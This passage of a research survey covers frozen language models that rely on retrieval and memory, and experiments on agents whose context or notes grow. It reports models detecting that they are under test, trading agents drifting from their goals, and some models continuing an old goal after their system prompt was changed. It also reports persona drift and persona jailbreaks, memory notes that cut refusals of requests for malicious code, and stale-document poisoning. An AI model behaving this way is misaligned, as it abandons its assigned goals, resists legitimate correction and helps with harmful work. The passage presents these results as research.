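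One of Andon Labs' simulations began on 10 August 2026. A smaller version of GPT-5 noted that its system date was 17 September 2025 and considered asking whether it should simulate the later date. The company found that once the model had identified the simulation, it started to question other details. For example, it reasoned that the simulation seemed simplified because suppliers would accept payment and deliver goods after a simple email.

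Andon Labs decided against replacing the fictional date with the current date before each run because the test would then change from day to day, and the company wanted to run the same test on future models. It asked OpenAI for a setting that would let testers choose the system date. An OpenAI employee replied that the team was mostly in favor but would not add it soon.

Another reason to keep the date fixed is that it affects unrelated answers, as described earlier. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of answers between correct and incorrect, about as many as changing the number of questions processed at once. None of the eleven widely used testing packages they checked fixed the date by default. They recommend that testers fix the date, record it and publish it with the results.

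With an open-weight model, the tester controls the whole prompt and can easily give the system and the scenario the same date. With a commercial model, the provider may add the true date where the tester can't change it. Fixing the scenario's date would then make the test repeatable, but the conflict between the two dates would reveal that it is a test.

Even if providers let testers choose the date, an agent with web access could still find the real one. A tester could block web access or supply an old copy of the web, but the agent could also infer from a missing or strangely limited internet that it is in a test.

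## Experiments on retrieval and notes as substitutes for learning

A search tool or a store of notes can give a frozen model facts that its weights lack. This helps only if the right text reaches the model and is still true. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how often that happens and what models do with text that is wrong or out of date.

### Six steps from a remark to an action

Suppose a user tells an agent "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" and a month later asks it to order food for a party. The remark affects the order only if the memory scaffold and the model get six steps right:

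| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to save | The software picks out the allergy | It saves the holiday plans from the same chat and skips the allergy |
| Condense | It writes a short note | The note reads "allergic to peanuts", without the danger |
| Store | It adds the note to the existing ones | It takes a later remark about shellfish for a correction and overwrites the peanuts |
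| Search | The request for party food brings up the note | "Party food" doesn't match "allergic", so the note stays in the store |
| Insert | The note enters the context with a few others | Notes about other guests' diets come with it, and the model mixes people up |
| Act | The model orders food without peanuts | It reads the note and orders satay anyway |

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) use the shortened allergy note as an example of an error in condensing. They tested four open-source memory systems on tasks that each stress a particular step. In one task, a character called Thorne builds clockwork figures only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One system noted that he builds them and tracks his motivation on a chart, but left out the threshold. When asked about a day when his motivation was 5, the model replied that he might still do a small related task. Using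 a stronger model to write the notes did not generally raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, partly because the notes became wordier.

An error made early on can be hard to recognise later. *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 467 wrong answers from an assistant that remembers conversations containing pictures. The researchers found the source of 394 errors by replacing the output of each step with a correct version and checking whether this fixed the answer. Searching accounted for 34% of these errors, writing notes for 18% and updating them for 10%. The remaining 38% arose only when the model answered. In one example, a note labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked for photos of frangipani, the assistant returned the wallflower and cited the note, so anyone who checked the answer against the stored notes would have found support for it.

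Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, found that search caused many more failures than the model's use of the retrieved notes. They asked GPT-5-mini 1,540 questions about ten long conversations, with three ways of storing the conversations and three ways of searching them. Depending on the combination, the model lacked the information it needed on 11–46% of questions. It had a relevant note but still answered wrongly on only 4–8%. The first range includes cases where the note had lost the necessary detail, so some of those failures came from condensing the conversations rather than search.

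An obvious remedy is to store conversations word for word, which preserves details. With the best search method, Yuan and colleagues got 81% of answers right from raw text, compared with 77% from extracted facts and 73% from summaries. But Garg and colleagues found that word-for-word storage was weakest on questions that depended on several scattered remarks, because the search had to find all of them and nothing linked them.

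### Notes that the model applies too widely

Even an accurate note can do harm if the model applies it to the wrong question. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), a single stored line about preferring short answers cut the median length of Gemini's answers from 482 words to 38, and the shorter answers left out information users needed for a decision. In another case, someone made a passing remark while organising a garage, and the memory system saved it as "gets anxious easily". With a note of this kind in its context, DeepSeek decided to withhold specific information for the user's sake in 61–78% of its written reasoning, compared with 1% with a neutral note.

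With a one-line instruction, the share of answers that silently left something out fell to between 2% and 8%. The models could still be brief, but they told the user what was missing.

Models are worse than people at choosing which notes are relevant. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports a gap of about 40% between models and humans in judging which of several stored preferences apply to a request. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, for example, unrelated preferences pushed the model toward party ideas. The same problem affects how agents use tools. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased notes degraded tool use at rates of 38–83%, depending on the model, compared with 5–12% for neutral notes.

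Users may not want more memory either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers written with and without access to memories. They preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. When the researchers told models to use memories aggressively, these figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The results varied by model, with people preferring the answer with memory more often than the one without it for GPT and Claude, but not for Gemini.

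### Outdated documents that override correct answers

A document that was accurate when written can also be out of date by the time an agent finds it. For forty years, American courts generally deferred to federal agencies' reading of unclear laws, but the Supreme Court ended this doctrine in 2024. Older legal guides still describe it as current. A probe that triggers a search whenever a model's knowledge looks stale would not help if the search returned one of those guides.

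*Stale-Document Poisoning* measures this problem with 317 questions whose correct answers have changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 about the policies of online platforms. The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept those that the model answered correctly. They then added one outdated document and asked again. In the main test, the prompt called the document the "most current" one and told the model to follow it over its prior knowledge. This table gives the share of correct answers that became wrong:

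| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. GPT-5.5 could give nearly all the current answers, but it changed 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine and far fewer in the other subjects.

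These rates partly measure instruction-following, because the prompt described the document falsely and told the model to follow it. A neutral prompt, which gave only the document's year and advice, is closer to an ordinary search. Under that prompt, the small Llama model switched to a wrong answer on 30% of the medical questions and the small Qwen model on 37%. Across the other three subjects, the rates were about 15–17% for Llama and 29–44% for Qwen. An outdated document can therefore mislead a model even when the prompt doesn't tell the model to trust it.

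Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found a similar effect in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from 2019 that come with short passages. They selected the questions whose answers can change over time and looked up the current answers in July 2025. For each of eight models, they calculated:

gap = share of answers matching current facts − share matching the old answer key

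A positive gap means that the model agrees more with the present than with 2019. The researchers measured it with and without the passages:

| Model | Gap without passage | Gap with passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +4.4 points | −14.9 points |
| Ministral 8B | +4.9 | −15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +4.7 | −13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.4 | −21.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | −7.8 | −7.6 |

The passages pulled seven of the eight models toward the old answers, while Llama 2 hardly changed. However, BoolQ is a reading test, so a model may reasonably answer from the passage. The current answers are also imperfect, with about 90% correct in a sample that people checked. The result is good evidence that old text changes answers, but weaker evidence that models rely on old text when a user clearly wants the latest facts.

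### Why dates do not solve the problem

*Stale-Document Poisoning* tested whether a model discounts a dated document once it is old, using 50 questions for which official sources showed exactly when the old advice stopped applying. The model saw the same document twice, once with the current date set to a time when the advice was valid and once with it set to a later date. A model that used the dates perfectly would give the old answer the first time and the new answer the second time.

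When given only the dates, the four models chose the old answer 4–14 percentage points less often after it had expired. When the prompt stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched answers all 50 times and Llama 3.1 70B at least 47 times. The two small models improved much less. The large models could follow a stated expiry date, but they rarely inferred from the dates alone that the advice had expired.

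Recognising outdated advice may not be enough to prevent errors either. When asked to classify documents, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded. When a separate prompt gave it the same kind of outdated advice and told it to follow the document, it failed to give the current answer to 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without a document. However, it also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so its labels did not distinguish outdated documents from current ones very well.

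Better search can keep some old documents out of the context. The researchers ranked documents by how well they matched the question and how recent they were, with a small bonus for text that announced a replacement. When the dates were correct, this ranking reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points in law and medicine. When the dates were wrong, the software never selected the current document. A web page whose publisher updates the date but not the advice could cause this failure.

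### Trusting the context or the weights

A model will sometimes err by following an outdated document in its context or by rejecting accurate news that contradicts its weights. Suppose an agent finds 100 documents that contradict what it learned, and the document is right in 80 cases and the weights in the other 20. Always following the document is better than always following the weights, but it still produces 20 errors, which the agent can avoid only by working out which source is current.

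*Stale-Document Poisoning* deliberately studies those 20 cases. It counts only questions that the model already answered correctly, so its rates don't show that search makes models less accurate overall. The small Qwen model answered only about 60% of the recently changed medical questions correctly on its own, but it corrected 35 of its 36 errors when given the current document. Six models in the Llama and Qwen families corrected 97–100% of their errors, and a current document never turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

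This is evidence against the idea that models generally refuse to believe new information. However, the prompt again told them to follow the document, and the news was a change in medical advice, not a surprising event in a year they thought had not arrived. Gemini has treated real news as fiction, so models can reject true information, but that evidence comes from users' logs, while controlled experiments have measured the opposite error.

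The right balance also changes as a model ages. More of the disagreements will involve events after its training cutoff, where the documents are more likely to be right, but the agent's own notes can go out of date too.

### How repeated summaries change a note

A scaffold that keeps condensing its notes can introduce errors even if nothing in the world has changed. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example rather than an experiment. A user likes mild spicy food, but one rewrite of the notes changes this to "likes spicy food" and a later one to "loves very spicy food". The agent then recommends chicken wings with ghost pepper, an extremely hot chilli.

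They propose measuring such drift with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the current note, K is the true content, and E converts each into an embedding, which is a vector of numbers. In practice, the raw record of the conversation stands in for K. The function sim is cosine similarity, which multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds the results and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

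Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how the measure works. In this invented example, the first number stands for mildness and the second for heat, and there is one extra rewrite:

| Version of the note | Embedding | Drift from the original | Drift from the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes mild spicy food | (4, 3) | 0 | – |
| Likes spicy food | (3, 4) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
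| Loves spicy food | (1.4, 4.8) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Loves very spicy food | (0, 5) | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Each vector has a length of 5, so the first rewrite has a similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96 and a drift of 0.04. No rewrite moves the note more than 0.06 from the previous version. Software that compared each note only with the previous one could approve all three changes, although the last note is far from what the user said. To detect the problem, it would have to compare the notes with the original record.

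Embedding distance is still a rough guide to harm. "Allergic" and "deathly allergic" may have similar embeddings, although confusing them could kill someone. A correct update, such as a new address, also increases a note's distance from the original record.

Lam and colleagues propose checks at three points. Before saving a note, the software would compare it with a protected set of core facts and reject contradictions. Before inserting a note into the context, it would check the note's source, the user's permission to see it and how recently the agent had used it. At regular intervals, it would correct the working notes against a permanent log of the original conversations. If each rewrite adds at most ε to the drift and the software corrects the notes every N rewrites, the drift should stay below about Nε, plus any error the correction leaves.

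They did not test these checks and present the benefits as hypotheses. They acknowledge that a strict filter could reject true changes, such as a user's new address, and that checking every note takes time. Under the rule about recent use, an outdated note that the agent consults every day would never expire. Outsiders can also plant false notes in an agent's memory, so the checks must deal with deception as well as mistakes.

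### Measured drift and imperfect checks

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, provide some evidence on both drift and checks. They examined 400 model-written notes about long conversations and found that between 17% and 21% lacked support even after a search through the earlier conversation. In one case, a woman hoped to start a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The model wrote that she was actively building the academy with her network's support.

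Such changes became more common as models rewrote their notes. When Gemma first extracted notes, 16% of them changed whether an event was planned, was uncertain or had already happened. By the fourth round, 78% did. For Qwen, the share rose from 12% to 93%. The set of notes and the settings also changed between rounds, so repeated rewriting may not explain the whole increase. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found a similar build-up of errors when models repeatedly translated the same text.

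Liu and Zhao then used three models to decide which notes to save. The models saved 59–90% of the unsupported notes. Showing them more of the earlier conversation helped them keep valid notes, but it made two of the three save more unsupported ones. Lam and colleagues propose a different method, a check against core facts, but it faces the same difficulty of rejecting bad notes without losing good ones.

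Stricter checks led some gatekeepers to reject valid notes. When the researchers asked the gatekeepers to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid notes fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's barely changed. Losing a valid note can matter as much as saving a false one. On questions that needed a particular note, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points.

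### Facts, skills and lessons from many cases

Retrieval works best when the answer is a fact the model only has to read. In the best combination Yuan and colleagues tested, retrieved text improved 79% of GPT-5-mini's answers. A skill is harder to supply, because the agent has to work out what many past cases have in common and when the lesson applies. Accumulated experience has mixed effects on an agent's ability, and it can also make the agent refuse fewer harmful requests.

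Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, show that a frozen model can gain a lot from past cases. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning an object and putting it away, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 54% of tasks without memory and 90% with full records of earlier successful attempts in its context. Systems that distilled those records into general lessons reached 58% to 85%. Lessons sometimes did better than full records in other environments. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 68% without memory, 66% with all the records and 74% with one type of distilled lesson.

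Lessons became less useful when the agent kept revising them. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that it could already solve. Each puzzle requires the solver to infer a rule from a few example grids. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved about 53% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

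Part of the fall could come from the choice of puzzles, because a model that solves a set once by chance may do worse on another attempt. A second experiment reduces this concern. It used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten tries, and the model's average success rate per try fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of revised lessons.

The researchers also varied what the agent could do to its notes. After 400 steps, its accuracy was 43% when it rewrote old notes, 64% when it could add and delete notes but not edit them, and 77% when it kept the raw records. Rewriting therefore caused much of the loss in accuracy, although some information was already missing from the first summary.

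More capable agents did not escape this pattern. Zhang and colleagues let four models inspect, revise and delete their own memories while working on similar puzzles:

| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, then lost some or all of the gain. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished ahead of where it started, so notes can leave an agent with a lasting improvement. But GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished worse than they would have with no memory.

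The lessons were also often too narrow. After learning from many puzzles of one type, agents could still solve exact repeats but failed on simple variations. An accounts clerk who learned this way might handle last month's invoices perfectly but be confused by a new supplier's layout.

Dorovatas and colleagues propose training general skills into the weights from time to time, which would also leave the agent with less to look up. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the raw records and summarising them only selectively. They still expect agents to need general lessons eventually, because raw records grow without limit and are hard to combine for a new kind of task.

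## Experiments on fixed models whose context or memory grows

Accumulated notes can change what an agent is willing to do as well as what it is able to do. In several experiments since 2025, researchers kept a model's weights fixed, let its context or store of notes grow, and checked whether the agent still pursued its assigned goal and refused harmful requests. The simplest experiments use one long session, in which the agent can still see everything it has read and done.

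### An investment fund with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a fictional investment fund called Apex Capital. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent looked up stock data and bought or sold shares. Each stock suited only one of the two goals.

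The researchers then pressured the agent to pursue the other goal. Investors complained by email about the fund's direction, and news articles praised its competitors. Once the agent gave in, further articles praised the change. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal. They worked best when they appealed to its training to be helpful, for example by arguing that it could help struggling pension funds.

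To measure goal drift, the researchers compared each run with one that had no pressure:

drift = share of money invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the agent invests 80% of its money in line with its goal when it is not under pressure and 60% when it is, its drift is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

The experiments used four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt also stated that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other one.

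That wording was not enough in a harder test, in which the agent first had to pursue profits so that it could reduce emissions later. It then had ten quarters to return to its main goal. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were generally more likely to keep stocks they should have sold than to buy new ones that conflicted with their goal.

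One possible cause is that the agent attends less to its instructions as they get further back in the context. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance alone did not explain it.

Arike and colleagues then restored the messages the agent had received but replaced its own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies. An agent that copied these replies perfectly would never call its trading tools and would get the maximum drift score without adopting any new goal. The researchers conclude that agents increasingly imitate patterns in their context, but they call the evidence only suggestive because most correlations were not statistically significant.

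### Newer models can inherit drift

Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks when it took over a history written by GPT-4o mini. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in newer models. Under pressure alone, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B hardly drifted in 30 quarters.

The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it manage the fund for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. A company could create the same situation by having a cheap model start a job and a stronger one finish it.

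Many of the models identified the right goal but did not fully act on it. When they took over a portfolio that suited the wrong goal, they invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. Confusion about the instructions may explain some of this, since GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when told that its budget included the stocks it already held.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched to the new one. An agent that copies its own past behavior can therefore fail to follow a legitimate correction.

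Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, where the agent was told to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Most of the newer models followed their instructions, and most recovered after inheriting GPT-4o mini's record. A low drift score shows that an agent follows its prompt, which is good only if the prompt's instructions are good. In this test, an agent that drifted would have treated the sickest patients sooner.

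### Leaving the assistant's character

A model in a long conversation may also stop behaving like the assistant its developer trained, which researchers call persona drift. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They recorded each model's activations as it played 275 characters, including a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. They then subtracted the average activations for these characters from the average when the model answered as itself. The result is a direction in the activations called the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it indicates how closely its current state resembles its usual one.

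Another model played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to their usual state when helping with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of that in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The models seem to have reacted mainly to what the user had just written, although that message also depended on the earlier conversation. A change of subject could reverse the shift. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of illegal trading information and answered unethical requests. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, it moved back toward its usual state and refused to help with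 a fake passport in half the attempts.

The further a model was from its usual state, the more likely it was to answer harmful questions, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The character a model played also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave more harmful answers. In one simulated conversation about AI consciousness, a user said their family was worried about them, and Qwen called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

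To test whether the position on the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues limited how far the models could move along it:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, v is the Assistant Axis with a length of 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it. The formula raises this position to the threshold τ if it is lower, and otherwise changes nothing. In Qwen and Llama, this limit reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. This result is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, but the jailbreaks assigned a character at the start. The researchers tested the limit against gradual drift in only a few example conversations, where it also prevented the harmful replies.

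Long conversations can also move a model toward its usual character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that models told to be sarcastic became less hostile over 100 turns, and models told to be cold became warmer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift after a Llama 2 model had talked to itself for only eight rounds. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues suggested that the system prompt has less influence as the conversation grows. The repeated-token test in the investment fund is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, but a chatbot may drift for different reasons than a trading agent.

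### Real coding sessions

Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used 57 real sessions with coding agents, which 29 people had donated. They copied each session at several points, added an unrelated question to the copy, such as what the model's favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (out of character) to 3 (fully assistant-like):

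gap = average score after meaningless text − average score after the real session

Twenty-three models read one especially long session, and 17 of them had a gap of at least 0.30. For example, after the meaningless text, one model replied that it had no preferences, but after the real session it chose Python. The gap was already present at the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Shuffled sessions and sessions about other work had similar effects, so the cause seems to be reading an agent's work in general, not the history of one project.

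When a session outgrows the context window, the scaffold condenses it into a summary, a step called compaction. The average gap changed by only 0.03 across 169 compactions. But an exchange of about 78 tokens, which restated that the model was an AI assistant and showed the expected format, restored the usual tone in nearly all the models.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which judge scores the answers. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 across the 57 sessions, but five judges disagreed even on whether the gap was positive or negative. The gap also varies widely among newer models. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a gap of 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, a smaller one for Claude Fable 5.1, and almost no gap for GPT-6.

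The questions mostly measured tone, and a model that names a favourite language is not dangerous. The practical effects were modest. Some Anthropic models added explanations when told to output a single command with no other text, which could break software designed to receive only the command.

### A coding agent that refused less often

Saved notes can carry the influence of one session into later ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that condenses its past work into strategies. It used the model Qwen3-Coder-480B and spent three rounds on ordinary software problems. The researchers then asked it to write malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its context. They measured the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests the agent declined, and the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful tasks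 it carried out:

| | Refusal rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No strategies | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| Strategies from ordinary work | 54.4% | 20.6% |
| Strategies and a reminder | 66.9% | 13.1% |

The refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, although the strategies came from ordinary programming and the weights had not changed. Attack success rose by only 20 points, because in the remaining quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor succeeded.

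The reminder told the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. Shao and colleagues think the agent had relied on past experience uncritically. If so, the reminder solved only part of the problem. The comparison also doesn't show whether the content of the strategies mattered or whether any long addition to the prompt would have had a similar effect.

### Copying what earned good ratings

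The strategies made the agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues studied agents whose users had asked for nothing harmful. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of the agent's actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request for which the previously successful action was wrong.

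In one medical case, the history favoured reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same advice to a new patient who reported having been shot. Across seven models, the average rate of unsafe responses was 71.8%, with GPT-5 the lowest and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. A reminder that memories were only for reference lowered the average to 51.4%. Without the histories, no model gave an unsafe response.

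The contrast with zero is strong evidence that the histories caused the errors. But the researchers wrote the cases to expose this weakness, so the 71.8% is a poor guide to how often such errors would occur in ordinary use. A real store would probably also contain cases in which reassurance had been the wrong response.

They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B, which built up its own history. Every ten rounds, they tested it on ten requests. Its behavior stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after giving a refund in response to an unreasonable demand, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings.

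This collapse was abrupt, whereas the same researchers saw a gradual decline in models that retrained their own weights. A monthly safety test could miss such a change for weeks. However, the experiment used only ten test requests, so each one changes the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. Other simulated histories also might not contain a similar turning point.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

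Zhao and colleagues tested how memory affected seven models, using notes collected only from harmless tasks. Some agents learned from 812 tasks on realistic copies of websites such as shops and forums, and others from 269 household tasks in a simulated home.

The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks from three benchmarks. BrowserART contains 100 harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser. The web portion of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 cases, and SafeAgentBench supplied 269 dangerous household instructions. This table shows attack success rates before and after the agents received a fixed set of notes:

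| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
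| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, although Claude's increase on BrowserART was six tasks out of 100 and could be chance on its own. GPT-4o graded the results, so some scores may be wrong, but Zhao and colleagues report that its grades correlated strongly with human annotators' grades.

In a separate experiment, the agents kept adding notes to memory as they worked. Attack success rose early and stayed above its original level for every model. The effect was small in the longest run, where Qwen3-32B's attack success rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55% as it completed more than 800 harmless tasks.

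### What the notes do

Long prompts can make models perform worse whatever they contain. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues removed the notes from the agents that learned as they worked and expanded the system instructions by the same average length. The table shows attack success rates on BrowserART:

| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
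| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The longer instructions raised the rates by at most three percentage points, so length explains little of the increase. However, GPT-4o wrote the extra instructions, which included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. On the household tasks, the longer instructions lowered Claude's attack success rate from 30.1% to 26.8%. Notes about unrelated subjects would have been a more neutral control.

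GPT-4o also behaved less safely on Agent-SafetyBench when it retrieved more notes at each step, although each note was harmless. In the household tests, agents that retrieved seven or nine notes did worse than those that retrieved one or three. A developer who has an agent retrieve more notes to make it more capable may therefore also make it less safe.

Harmless advice can encourage a harmful action. In one example, an agent received an instruction to pour water over an alarm clock and turn the clock on. The accompanying notes advised the agent to focus on the objects it needed, to find an object before using it, and not to worry about extra steps. This advice is sensible for tidying a room, but it doesn't cover when to stop.

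Three annotators examined cases in which notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 50% of the cases to general advice about carrying out tasks and 45% to actions that are harmless in most settings but dangerous in some, such as lighting a flame. In the other 5%, the notes had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly.

On the household tasks, formatting accounted for 18–39% of these cases, depending on the model. Some of the agents had therefore seemed safe only because they failed to produce a usable plan. The notes made them more competent but not necessarily less cautious. Attack success rates depend on both willingness and ability, so they can overstate how much an agent's caution has declined.

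Zhao and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the prompt influenced the output of three Qwen models. They multiplied the strength of each connection that carries information between words by the sensitivity of the model's prediction error to that connection. The notes had a strong influence even in the later layers, while the expanded instructions had much less. This confirms that the models used the notes, but not that this influence made the answers unsafe.

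### Saving refusals as well

Real agents receive harmful as well as harmless requests, and they may save notes about both. To simulate this, Zhao and colleagues mixed notes from 50 harmful tasks with the harmless experience. The agent had carried out all the harmful tasks in one version and refused them all in another. In a third, the notes included both responses.

GPT-4o became steadily less safe when its memory contained notes about carrying out harmful tasks. Storing notes about refusing such tasks largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when the memory also contained examples of compliance. But GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often.

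An agent that learns from examples of refusal may therefore not learn what made the refused requests harmful. A developer could save a reason with each refusal, such as "this would have exposed a customer's address", but these experiments did not test whether better explanations would help. The experiments also controlled which responses entered the store. In ordinary use, an agent's early responses would determine many of its later examples, so a few mistakes at the start could matter more than they did in these experiments.

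### Changes in tools and workflow

An agent with frozen weights can also become less safe when its tools or scaffold change. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could write a tool for a harmless job, such as unpacking a compressed folder. In the second, it could reuse that tool where security mattered, for example on a folder designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer.

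On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, sometimes because the tool was insecure and sometimes because the agent skipped a necessary check even though the tool was sound. That average does not show how much of the risk came from reuse, because an agent that writes a new tool for every job can also write an insecure one.

The researchers also let a program improve the workflow of a coding agent that used Qwen2.5-72B. The program was rewarded only for solving ordinary programming problems. In the resulting workflow, the model made three independent attempts and a final step combined them into one answer. On requests for malicious code, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and attack success rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

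A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the final step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%. The match is only approximate because attempts at the same request are not really independent, but it shows how a system can refuse far less often even if the model inside it is as cautious as before.

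### Estimates from simulated agents

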